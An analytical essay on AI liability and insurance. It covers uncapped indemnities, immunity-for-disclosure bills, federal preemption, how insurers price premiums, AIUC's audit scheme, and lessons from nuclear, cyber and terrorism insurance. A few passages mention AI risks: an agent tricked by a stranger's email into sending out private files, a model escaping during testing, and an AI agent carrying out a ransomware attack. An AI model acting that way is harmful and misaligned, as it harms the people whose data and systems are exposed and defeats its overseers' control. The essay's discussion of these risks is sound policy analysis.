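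Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are commitments to cover another party's losses without limit. Weil and Arnold would let companies freely waive or reassign liability among themselves, but not liability for harm to people who didn't sign the contract.

They reply that the risk of lawsuits overwhelming developers depends on the type of harm. Excess litigation is most likely in fields such as healthcare, where patients often do badly despite good care, and least likely where the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as an AI catastrophe would be. This is a fair answer for disasters but a weaker one for everyday misuse, which would account for most court cases.

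Their main historical evidence is climate change. The basic science has been reasonably clear for decades, but this alone did not get fossil fuel companies to cut emissions, because most of the damage falls on other people. They conclude that companies respond when they have to pay, and see liability as the nearest equivalent to a carbon price for AI.

After Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms, according to *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, a 2021 study by Benedikt Downar and colleagues. That reduction is worthwhile but far smaller than slowing climate change requires, so on balance the example supports Weil and Arnold.

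They also point out two differences between climate change and AI risk. Governments can tax carbon by the tonne before it does any damage, but nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it. Investigators can generally trace an AI system's harm to the company that built it, whereas no one can trace a flood to one oil company's fuel.

The second point seems too optimistic, because an attacker can combine several models, or download an open one and run it on a private computer where no developer keeps logs. Liability also takes effect later than a carbon tax. A company pays a carbon tax every year, while it still has time to change, but it pays nothing for a rare disaster until the disaster happens, when the liability may exceed everything the company owns. Insurance could turn that liability into a yearly premium, but only if insurers can price the risk.

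### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. In return, developers would have to publish documentation about each model and keep it up to date. Reckless developers would lose the protection.

The argument for such a safe harbour is that a company will publish as little as it can if it fears its documents will be used against it. Legal protection gives it a reason to publish more and spares it the cost and unpredictability of lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues argue for capping liability rather than removing it. They think labs might volunteer for certification and thorough documentation in return for a cap like the one in American nuclear law, at a time when mandatory certification faces political obstacles.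 They concede that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

Weil and Arnold consider immunity risky while so much about AI's dangers and safeguards is unknown. They say granting it for measures as light as transparency and outside verification would be historically unusual. A developer can already tell a jury that it followed good disclosure practices, and the jury can count that as evidence of care. Full immunity would remove a developer's reason to take any precaution the law does not list, so the developer would buy the $20 million safeguard from the earlier example only if the law listed it.

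Disclosure seems to be the weakest basis for granting immunity. Ball's proposal would grant it for a certificate, which at least requires meeting a safety standard. A developer that earned immunity by publishing could accurately describe a serious danger, leave it unfixed and owe its victims nothing. The immunity would also remove the liability that the disclosure could have helped insurers price.

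States have so far been wary of such deals, as the failure of SB 813 showed. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push in the opposite direction by senators of both parties, who want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models.

### Federal preemption and Anthropic's position

Congress could also weaken liability through preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Negligence is mostly state law, so a broad preemption clause could remove negligence liability for AI without mentioning immunity.

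Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law it designed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a confidential draft would preempt some state AI laws. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, which it defines much as California's SB 53 does.

Safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic then said it would revise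 the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

A federal act that overrides "state AI laws" could bar negligence claims if that term includes ordinary tort law. Anthropic's published policy favours plaintiffs on this point. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asks Congress to limit preemption to specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and related reporting. Outside those functions, state statutes and common-law claims, including negligence, would survive. Anthropic also proposes that complying with the federal rules should not by itself "confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Its stated position is therefore closer to Weil and Arnold's than to the RISE Act.

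The framework also says that federal law should not displace state law "by implication", which is worth stating explicitly. The federal car safety statute said that complying with its standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and the suit would have undercut that choice. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federal agency approved its testing plan and a plaintiff later said the plan was careless.

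That argument matters more as proposals for federal control grow. Amodei's November 30 essay lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development. Liability is not one of the five. Yet on the same day, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers. Congress has done little so far, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to pass a bill.

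### Whether lawsuits punish candour

If published findings help plaintiffs, developers have a reason to publish less informative ones. They can write "low risk" instead of giving a number. They can skip a test that might reveal a danger, because the danger is harder to call foreseeable if nobody has looked for it. They can also have lawyers commission the test and then claim the results are privileged.

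Something like this has happened in cybersecurity. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and often refused to share written findings with insurers. This deprived companies of advice that could have prevented the next breach and insurers of data they needed for pricing. Trout notes that critics accuse insurers of encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. The problem also arises for reasons other than lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster.

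Courts already limit some of these tactics. A developer cannot avoid liability for negligence by refusing to investigate a risk, because the standard is what a careful company should have known. Privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. These rules help only after someone has sued, and they cannot supply the results of tests that nobody ran.

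Disclosure laws apply before any lawsuit and dictate what developers must publish. The state laws require a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment, but a developer still chooses most of the tests and the wording. California also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report dangers. This makes it riskier to hide a finding that several engineers have seen, but it helps less if the company never planned the test that would have revealed the danger.

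Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, as Neely (2026) describes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Shareholders can bring similar claims over what a company tells investors. Such suits discourage lies, but they also make vague language safer than precise language, because "we take safety seriously" is hard to prove false. California's law reduces this problem by exempting statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest estimate that turns out wrong should therefore not bring a penalty, though a victim could still cite it in a negligence suit.

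A better remedy may be to have someone outside the company write the assessments. Neely reports that six METR staff now work inside Anthropic with access close to that of its own risk teams. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily and still decides what falls into each category.

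Strict liability would also reduce the legal risk of candour. If a developer must pay whether or not it was careful, whether it owes compensation no longer depends on a frank memo about a weak safeguard. The memo could still matter to a claim for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

Aviation law has a narrower fix that leaves negligence liability in place. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's report, including its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in a suit for damages. They can still use the facts its investigators collected. Under a similar rule for AI incident reports, a developer could explain what it thinks went wrong without giving victims a statement to use against it in court, and victims could still demand the logs.

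## How an insurer turns information into a premium

A court judges a developer's precautions after someone has been hurt. An insurer has to judge them beforehand and name a price:

premium = expected insured loss + loadings

The expected insured loss is the amount the insurer expects, on average, to pay in claims over the year. Loadings are the amounts it adds for expenses, the cost of holding enough capital to pay a very large claim, possible error in the estimate, and profit.

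Suppose a developer wants $300 million of liability cover, and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected insured loss is $3 million a year. Staff, brokers and other expenses add $600,000. The insurer must also be able to find $300 million at short notice. If its investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, capital set aside for this policy alone would cost $24 million a year. But the same $300 million could back ten such policies if their risks were unrelated, because the chance of two or more claims in one year would be below 1 in 200. Each policy's share of the capital cost would then be $2.4 million, and the premium would be $6 million. The loss ratio, which is expected claims divided by the premium, would be 50%.

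### From application to renewal

The insurer first sends an application form. For companies that use AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and how closely people supervise it. It also suggests asking who manages AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. The report mostly concerns companies that build on or use frontier models, but an insurer would take a frontier developer through the same steps.

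The underwriter then puts the applicant in a class with similar risks. An agent that trades shares for a brokerage belongs in a different class from one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both run on the same model. Underwriters may be too generous at this stage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

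For an established risk, the insurer estimates the expected loss from past claims for that class of risk. When there are too few claims, it has to model how losses would occur, as insurers do for hurricanes. Trout notes that this costs more, so insurers tend to do it only where a single loss could be very large. For smaller policies, they often sell limited cover first and learn what to charge from the claims that follow.

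The terms of the policy determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. Suppose a developer owes $400 million, and its policy has a $20 million deductible and a $300 million limit above that. The developer pays the deductible first, the insurer pays the next $300 million, and the developer pays the remaining $80 million. An exclusion can reduce the insurer's share to zero, for instance if the policy excludes acts of war and the loss came from an attack by a foreign government.

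A policy's wording can matter as much as the numbers used to price it. Suppose a faulty update makes an AI agent lose $9,000 for each of 500 customers, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible per loss. If the policy treats these as 500 separate losses, the insurer pays nothing, but if it treats them as one loss of $4.5 million, the insurer pays $4.49 million. Even an underwriter who knows the exact probability of the faulty update can't price the policy until the wording makes clear how to count the losses.

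Conditions of cover are things the customer must do to stay insured. Cyber insurers commonly require a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer might require what Trout and colleagues call the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open customer files would not be allowed to send email, because a stranger's email could trick it into sending back those files.

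Inspections check whether the customer is meeting the conditions, and at renewal the insurer sets the price again. Most policies last a year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, by renewal agents could handle tasks eight times as long as when the underwriter set the price.

### Two developers that look the same

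Suppose two developers each want $300 million of cover. The careful one has a 1% chance each year of a $300 million claim, and the careless one has a 5% chance. Before loadings, the fair annual premiums are $3 million and $15 million.

If the insurer cannot tell the careful developer from the careless one, it has to charge both the average, $9 million. The careful developer would pay $6 million a year more than its expected claims, so it has reason to leave. If it left, the insurer would collect $9 million from the careless developer against expected claims of $15 million, and would have to raise the price to $15 million. This process, called adverse selection, leaves the careful developer with no cover at a price worth paying.

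The average price also gives the careless developer no reason to improve, even though becoming as careful as its rival would reduce expected harm by $12 million a year.

The careful developer can escape this by proving that it is careful, and should be willing to spend up to $6 million a year to do so. Once it has, the insurer can guess that the silent developer is the careless one. In theory, then, good companies will reveal what they know even if no law requires it. But the proof has to be something that a careless company can't produce, so a well-written safety policy isn't enough. The careful developer also has to know that its risk is 1%, which no frontier developer can currently show.

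Companies that look alike can differ a great deal. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' frontier models, the results varied widely, although the models were similar in age and ability. Trout and colleagues attribute the gap largely to safeguards. They also report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. In the example above, the careful developer's premium should be 80% lower than the careless developer's, so even a 25% discount would leave it badly overcharged.

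### What a premium of 6 to 10% pays for

Few people have estimated what catastrophic cover would cost a frontier developer. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few large ones might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for about 6 to 10% of the policy limit each year. This estimate is based on impressions of how insurers would respond to a hypothetical legal requirement, not on quotes for a real company. For comparison, a typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5% of its limit, and cover for technology companies' professional errors costs 0.3 to 3%. Trout expects that insurers would refuse to sell catastrophic AI cover much beyond $500 million.

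A premium of 6 to 10% on a $300 million policy is $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers usually aim for a loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) of 40 to 60%. At that ratio, they would expect to pay between $7.2 million (40% of $18 million) and $18 million (60% of $30 million) in claims each year. If every claim were for the full limit, that would imply a 2.4 to 6% chance of a claim each year, or one claim every 17 to 42 years on average.

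This could be a sincere estimate, since one serious cyberattack could do $300 million of damage. But the usual loss ratio may not apply to such an unusual risk, and a much safer developer could face the same price. If the insurer had to set aside the whole $300 million just for the earlier developer with a 1% chance of a claim, the premium would be $3 million for expected claims, $600,000 for expenses and $24 million for capital. The total is 9.2% of the limit, near the top of Trout's range, without any charge for ignorance. A large insurer could probably charge less, because the capital that backs its hurricane policies could also back an AI policy. But it could not share capital as freely among AI developers if one new method of attack might work on all their models.

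The rest of the price may well compensate the insurer for what it doesn't know about the risk. If three insurers estimate the chance of a claim against the same developer at 1%, 3% and 5%, the developer will buy from the one that estimated 1%. If the true chance is 3%, that insurer has won the business because it underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. An experienced insurer protects itself by adding a margin whenever it thinks rivals' estimates could differ widely from its own.

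Disclosure could shrink this margin. If all three insurers saw the same test results and incident records, their estimates should move closer, and each would have less to fear from winning. Disclosure would do little to reduce the cost of capital, unless it showed that developers are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. It could raise the expected loss, because some developers will turn out to be more dangerous than insurers had assumed.

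Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of Trout's 6 to 10% reflects risk and how much reflects the insurer's lack of information. An insurer could measure this by quoting for the same developer twice, once from public documents and once after full access to its staff and systems. If the quote fell from $27 million to $10 million, the missing information had been adding $17 million a year to the premium.

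### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can increase or reduce harm, even when the premium is correct. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 3% chance each year of causing a $300 million accident. It buys cover and takes less care, and the chance rises to 4%, an effect called moral hazard. If the insurer then requires stricter testing and checks that it happens, the chance might fall to 2%. Compared with no insurance, that prevents $3 million of expected harm a year. If the insurer only sends out a form, and the chance falls from 4% to 3.8%, the public is at greater risk than it was without insurance, although victims are more likely to be paid.

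Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when insurance improves a developer's conduct overall, and a net hazard effect when insurance worsens it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a stake in this debate but did not fund the paper. The model allows for either effect. If a developer already takes the right amount of care, insurance cannot improve its conduct and might worsen it. Insurance can help only if something is already pushing care below the right level and the insurer's monitoring and conditions outweigh the moral hazard.

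Trout thinks the most room for improvement is in preventing catastrophic harm to people who are not the developer's customers, such as crimes committed by a model that escapes during testing. A company wins business by fixing a problem customers notice, such as a product that makes things up, but gets much less credit for preventing a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. Frontier developers are also racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimists, and competitors can copy the results of expensive safety research. An insurer that covers several developers benefits from such research no matter which of them uses it.

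Trout used to see judgment-proof developers as the main problem, but now thinks the problem is smaller for the largest companies. Commercial insurers could cover perhaps $20 billion at most, which is small compared with the assets of Google or Microsoft. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that putting more money at stake is not enough, and that somebody has to inspect the work.

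Monitoring can change behaviour. In a study of American motorists that Trout cites, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and that they became a further 30% safer after accepting it. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, so a developer seeking hundreds of millions of dollars of cover should also get close attention.

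But competition weakens the insurer's incentive to help. If one insurer spends $2 million making a developer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the improved developer a cheaper policy the next year. Trout does not estimate the size of the net effect for AI, so the case for it rests on theory and analogy with other industries.

### Care and activity

The harm a company causes depends on how carefully it acts and on how much it does. A delivery driver takes more care by slowing down near a school, and reduces activity by making fewer trips. For a frontier developer, care includes testing models and filtering dangerous requests. Activity includes how many people use its models and how much the models are allowed to do.

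Total harm can grow even as care improves. AIUC estimates that recorded incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, but the yearly number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The company warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and some of the improvement probably came from users learning where the systems work well.

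Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers mostly base premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, because they have no good way to measure its security. AI insurers may have the same problem. Trout accepts this but argues that even a crude premium can discourage excessive activity.

Suppose the premium is 2% of a developer's revenue. The developer is considering a new service for hospitals that would bring in $100 million in revenue and $1.5 million in profit before insurance. The service would add $2 million to the premium, so the developer doesn't launch it. Fewer people are therefore exposed to the model, even though the insurer has learned nothing about the developer's safeguards. If companies are releasing products faster and more widely than is good for society, as Trout suspects, that reduction is an improvement.

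A premium based on revenue would discourage a careful company's hospital service as much as a careless company's. A flat yearly fee would not have this effect, because it would not rise when the developer took on another customer. A revenue-based premium would also miss some of the most worrying activity. A model that a company uses only for its own research earns nothing from customers, but it could still escape or be stolen. A premium based on how much computing the company's models use would cover this better, but the insurer would need the developer to report that figure.

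### Why publish what an insurer can ask for?

An insurer can refuse cover until a developer answers its questions, and it can ask about things that no developer should publish, such as conversations containing customers' private data or details of an unfixed security flaw. If the only aim were an accurate premium for the developer, private disclosure would look better than public disclosure.

In practice, insurers often don't ask for much information. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires that often don't show whether a company has set up its safeguards properly. Brokers and customers push for quick, undemanding assessments, and an insurer that asks for more may lose the sale to one that asks for less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same pressure in AI insurance. A legal duty to publish would help, because a developer could not avoid it by switching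 insurers.

Repeating the work is also expensive. If a proper evaluation of a frontier model costs $2 million and five insurers each carry one out, they spend $10 million to learn roughly the same thing. They could instead share one evaluation, either published or confidential, so the expense is a reason for common testing more than for publication.

Insurers have no leverage over a developer that doesn't buy from them. Some developers may go without cover, and others may use a captive, an insurance company that they own. A pure captive insures only its parent. Captives are common among large companies because they save on overheads, avoid an outside insurer's mark-up and let the company share less information. But when a developer insures with its own captive, both the premium and any loss stay within the group.

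Trout expects the largest AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, to insure themselves through captives if the law lets them. A captive might know everything about its parent's models and still do little to restrain the parent, because it has no separate interest to protect and would share the parent's optimism and hurry to beat rivals. Trout would therefore not let pure captives satisfy any legal duty to insure. Without such a rule, outside insurers might never examine the developers whose models matter most, and the public would have to rely on what those developers publish.

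Published information also reaches people who have no contract with the developer, such as a hospital's patients or its cyber insurer, and whose questions the developer has no reason to answer.

Even AIUC, which sells private assessment, doesn't think it is enough. Trout and colleagues conclude that some mandatory disclosure will probably be necessary, since developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. They want the law to require developers to report severe incidents, and they want a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. An insurer couldn't tell from an anonymous database which developer should pay more, just as it can't from the states' yearly summaries.

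The best arrangement is probably a mix of public and confidential disclosure. Developers could publish the facts about incidents that the state laws leave out, and say whether an independent tester had confirmed them. These facts are useful to many people and of little help to an attacker. Developers could share logs, customer data and details of unfixed flaws only with insurers and auditors who agreed to keep them secret.

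### AIUC's standards, audits and risk models

In July 2026 AIUC published a plan for insuring AI agents. Trout wrote it with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The plan would replace the yearly questionnaire with a technical standard, repeated tests and a steady supply of data.

| Part of the scheme | What it does | What it needs from developers |
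|---|---|---|
| Standard | Lists the safeguards an agent must have | Evidence of filters, limits on access and plans for incidents |
| Audits | Check the safeguards yearly and repeat technical tests every few months | Access to systems, staff and records |
| Loss model | Estimates how often an agent fails, how badly and how widely a company uses it | Realistic test conditions and data on use |
| Catastrophe model | Estimates losses that hit many customers at once | Which models and versions each customer depends on |
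| Claims investigation | Finds out whether the model or the customer's set-up was at fault | Logs, version histories and a way to rerun the failure |

The company's own standard, AIUC-1, changes every quarter. For example, it calls for filters that guard against invented answers by checking whether an agent's statements are supported by its sources. The agent must also pass outside tests to earn a certificate. More general standards, such as the international ISO 42001, require companies to define how they will test but set no passing score. Auditors would work in two rounds, giving the audited company time in between to fix the faults they found. If it didn't fix them, it would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

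Trout and AIUC's founders argue that many companies would accept this burden because insurance helps them sell. Small AI vendors already buy cover to win large business customers, and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. AIUC would benefit if insurers asked for its own standard, as the plan acknowledges. The plan argues that insurers are better judges than ordinary certifiers because insurers lose money when they are wrong. This is true only of a certifier that pays a substantial share of the claims.

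The plan also gives a pricing formula. The insurer multiplies the average cost of a failure by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, and divides by one minus the profit margin. If an agent makes 2 million payments a year, gets one in 100,000 wrong and loses $5,000 each time, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer might multiply this by 0.75 for good safeguards, 1.4 for work in finance and 1.2 for dependence on a widely used model, which gives $126,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $140,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so a real insurer would charge more.

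The insurer would estimate the probability of a failure from performance evaluations, which run the agent through realistic tasks and count its mistakes. It would estimate how much a failure could cost from past incidents and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do damage. Unlike past claims, these tests measure the agent as it is now, and they can show differences in risk between two companies that use the same model.

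Tests work much better for common failures than for rare ones. If an agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 simulated payments, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so an agent that makes 2 million payments a year could still get about 600 of them wrong. Ruling out a disaster that might happen once in a million uses would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and even those would prove little if real attackers behaved differently from the testers.

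AIUC hopes to later replace much of the auditing with data from frontier developers and cloud companies. They could tell an insurer how often a customer uses a model, whether the customer has switched off its content filters, how often the filters block something, and which tools its agents use. Motor insurers already collect speed and mileage from devices in vans in a similar way. With this data, light users would no longer pay for heavy ones. But insurers would then depend on frontier developers for much of what they knew about the developers' own products, and a developer might be more willing to report that a customer had switched off a filter than that the filter didn't work.

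For now, AIUC recommends that policies for companies using AI agents exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying frontier model, because one such failure could affect thousands of customers at once. A bank's or shop's policy would therefore not cover a loss caused by the model. The frontier developer would lose money from the failure only if its customers sued it, demanded compensation in their contracts, or switched to a competitor.

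## What insurers have done with new risks, from nuclear power to AI

Insurers have priced new risks before, often with very few past losses to guide them. Their record with nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics offers some evidence on whether better information leads to better prices. Much of this evidence comes from an appendix to Trout's paper. The paper argues that insurers can cope with catastrophic risks they recognise, so it is important to check what each number measures.

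### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, but insurers hesitated to cover a meltdown. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance and promised government money for losses above that coverage. Insurers pooled their funds in American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body that covers harm to the public from an accident. Because it has no competitor, it can recover the cost of a disaster from premiums over the many years that follow.

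The nuclear power industry had almost no accidents to learn from. In 1975 a government study estimated the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at one in 20,000 per year of operation. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about one in 400, which is 50 times higher (Trout calls the gap "two orders of magnitude", which would be 100 times). According to Trout, a 1992 study of the industry's accident record showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

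A country with a hundred reactors would have a serious accident every 200 years by the government's figure and every four years by the insurers'. In 1979, four years after the government study, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That is just one event, but it would have been very unlikely if the government had been right. But the United States has run about a hundred reactors for most of the time since then without another meltdown, so the insurers' figure of one in 400 now looks much too high. Safety reforms after Three Mile Island probably explain some of the difference.

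A premium also includes loadings, so unless an analyst removes them, an insurer with a loss ratio of 50% will appear to expect twice as many accidents as it actually does. The insurers may therefore have privately put the chance of an accident at about one in 800.

The insurers had a stronger reason than the government to be pessimistic, because they would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Nothing in this history suggests that they also had better accident data. The history supports the idea that it helps to have someone with money at stake estimate a danger, but it doesn't show that publishing more information improved the estimate.

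The better evidence about what insurers know comes from individual power stations. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and converts their findings into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the site's basic premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index compiled by the operators' own institute, even though the institute usually keeps its index private. The insurers' engineers and people inside the industry seem to roughly agree on which plants are well run.

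This is the best evidence among the cases here that an insurer can tell a careful operator from a careless one. But the insurer got its information by inspecting sites, and it had unusual power to do so because an operator who disliked the inspections could not switch to a less demanding insurer. We also can't tell from the correlations whether the surcharges made any plant safer.

The nuclear insurance pool has never had to price the very worst accidents, because others bear the losses above its policy limits. Its member insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests they have grown more confident in their prices. Yet after inflation, the most they will pay for an accident is not much higher than in 1957. Decades of inspections seem to have improved how insurers price nuclear cover without much increasing the amount they offer.

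### Cyber insurance

The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost. American states then began to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and insurers could use these notices to count one kind of incident. Schwarcz and Wolff say this is why most early policies were really data-breach insurance. Insurers were slower to cover attacks that companies could keep quiet, such as ransomware and espionage.

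Of these cases, this is the clearest example of disclosure helping a market to form. The laws required companies to disclose a particular kind of loss, and insurers covered that kind first. The useful disclosures were reports of individual incidents, and there were many to learn from because ordinary businesses filed them.

The data didn't stay useful for long. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caused a surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not expected. In response, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

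Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers have failed to price or reduce the risk of individual companies. They point to the questionnaires and revenue-based premiums described above, and to insurers' claims records, which did not always show which safeguards a company had because lawyers sometimes kept that information out of writing. From their longer study, CSIS cites the harsher charge that insurers arguably helped finance the ransomware business by routinely reimbursing customers who paid ransoms.

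Trout replies that insurers priced the total well. In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. The American cyber insurance industry still had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years. Even among insurers that wrote the largest and most complicated policies, only the worst 5% paid out more than they earned in premiums between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, again without a large rise in premiums.

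Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. Employees suddenly worked from home on poorly protected computers, and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official advice, which was easy to fake. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels.

These two accounts mostly concern different things. An insurer might have two customers who each pay $100,000 a year, a careful one with expected claims of $10,000 and a careless one with expected claims of $90,000. The insurer expects to pay out $100,000 of its $200,000 in premiums, a healthy loss ratio of 50%, even though the careful customer pays ten times its expected claims and the careless one pays only slightly more than its own.

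Trout's loss ratios therefore support the claim that insurers charged enough in total. Trout accepts that they don't show whether insurers priced each customer accurately, and they don't rebut Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that a company saved little by improving its security. That complaint matters more to anyone who hopes insurance will make AI developers more careful.

Even as evidence about totals, the 2017 figure is weaker than it looks, because much of NotPetya's cost fell on ordinary property insurance and would not appear in the loss ratio for cyber insurance. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies and fought its insurers in court for years before settling. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces to NotPetya the idea of "silent cyber", which means cyber losses that fall on policies written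 without them in mind. By 2020 Lloyd's had told its insurers to state in every property policy whether it covered cyberattacks.

The pandemic explanation also doesn't fit the timing, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before any lockdowns. The pandemic probably made an existing problem much worse. Insurers deserve credit for recovering afterwards, but the recovery shows only that they could raise prices quickly after being wrong. That works when losses arrive steadily and policies last a year, but it would help little if the first large loss bankrupted the insurer.

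Cyber insurers haven't yet faced such a loss, and they have avoided promising to cover one. Trout notes that their profits depend partly on exclusions and on low sublimits, which cap what a policy pays for a particular kind of loss. Estimates of the damage from a cyber catastrophe range from about $24 billion in insured American losses to $1.1 trillion in wider economic losses over five years. Trout thinks the estimates differ mostly because the studies count different things, and that they might otherwise agree to within a factor of ten. A tenfold difference in expected losses would still change the basic premium tenfold.

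AI may soon make cyber insurers' claims data less useful. William Altman of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, points out that criminals used to need a paid team to run a ransomware attack, which limited how many companies were worth attacking. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described an operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. If AI makes attacks cheap enough, criminals could profit from attacking a dentist's office that wasn't worth attacking before, and the office's lack of past claims would be little help in predicting next year's losses.

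### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, in the United States and elsewhere, had prompted little reaction. The attacks of September 11 cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion, making them the most expensive event in the history of insurance up to that time.

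Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport can hardly have risen that much in a few months. The old price was close to zero because insurers had not considered an attack on this scale. The new price reflected fear and a shortage of capital as well as risk.

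More disclosure by the insured companies would not have helped. Even if the owners of an office tower had published everything they knew about its steel, exits and security guards, an insurer would have learned nothing about the hijackers' plans. Disclosure improves a price only if the company disclosing knows something relevant. An AI developer can report how easily its model gives help with a weapon, but it usually doesn't know how many people want to build one.

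Firms have since built models of terrorism risk, and some evidence suggests that insurers now charge different industries different prices for terrorism cover. Underwriters tell researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a more useful comparison because insurers in different lines of business had prepared for it differently. Life insurers plan for epidemics using records of past outbreaks and models of how diseases spread, and European rules require them to hold capital against a sudden rise in deaths. They came through COVID-19 fairly well.

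Insurers that sold business-interruption cover, which replaces a company's income when it has to close, took heavy losses during the pandemic. They had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics but lost in court because the wording was unclear. Cyber insurers also took losses, for the reasons Trout gives.

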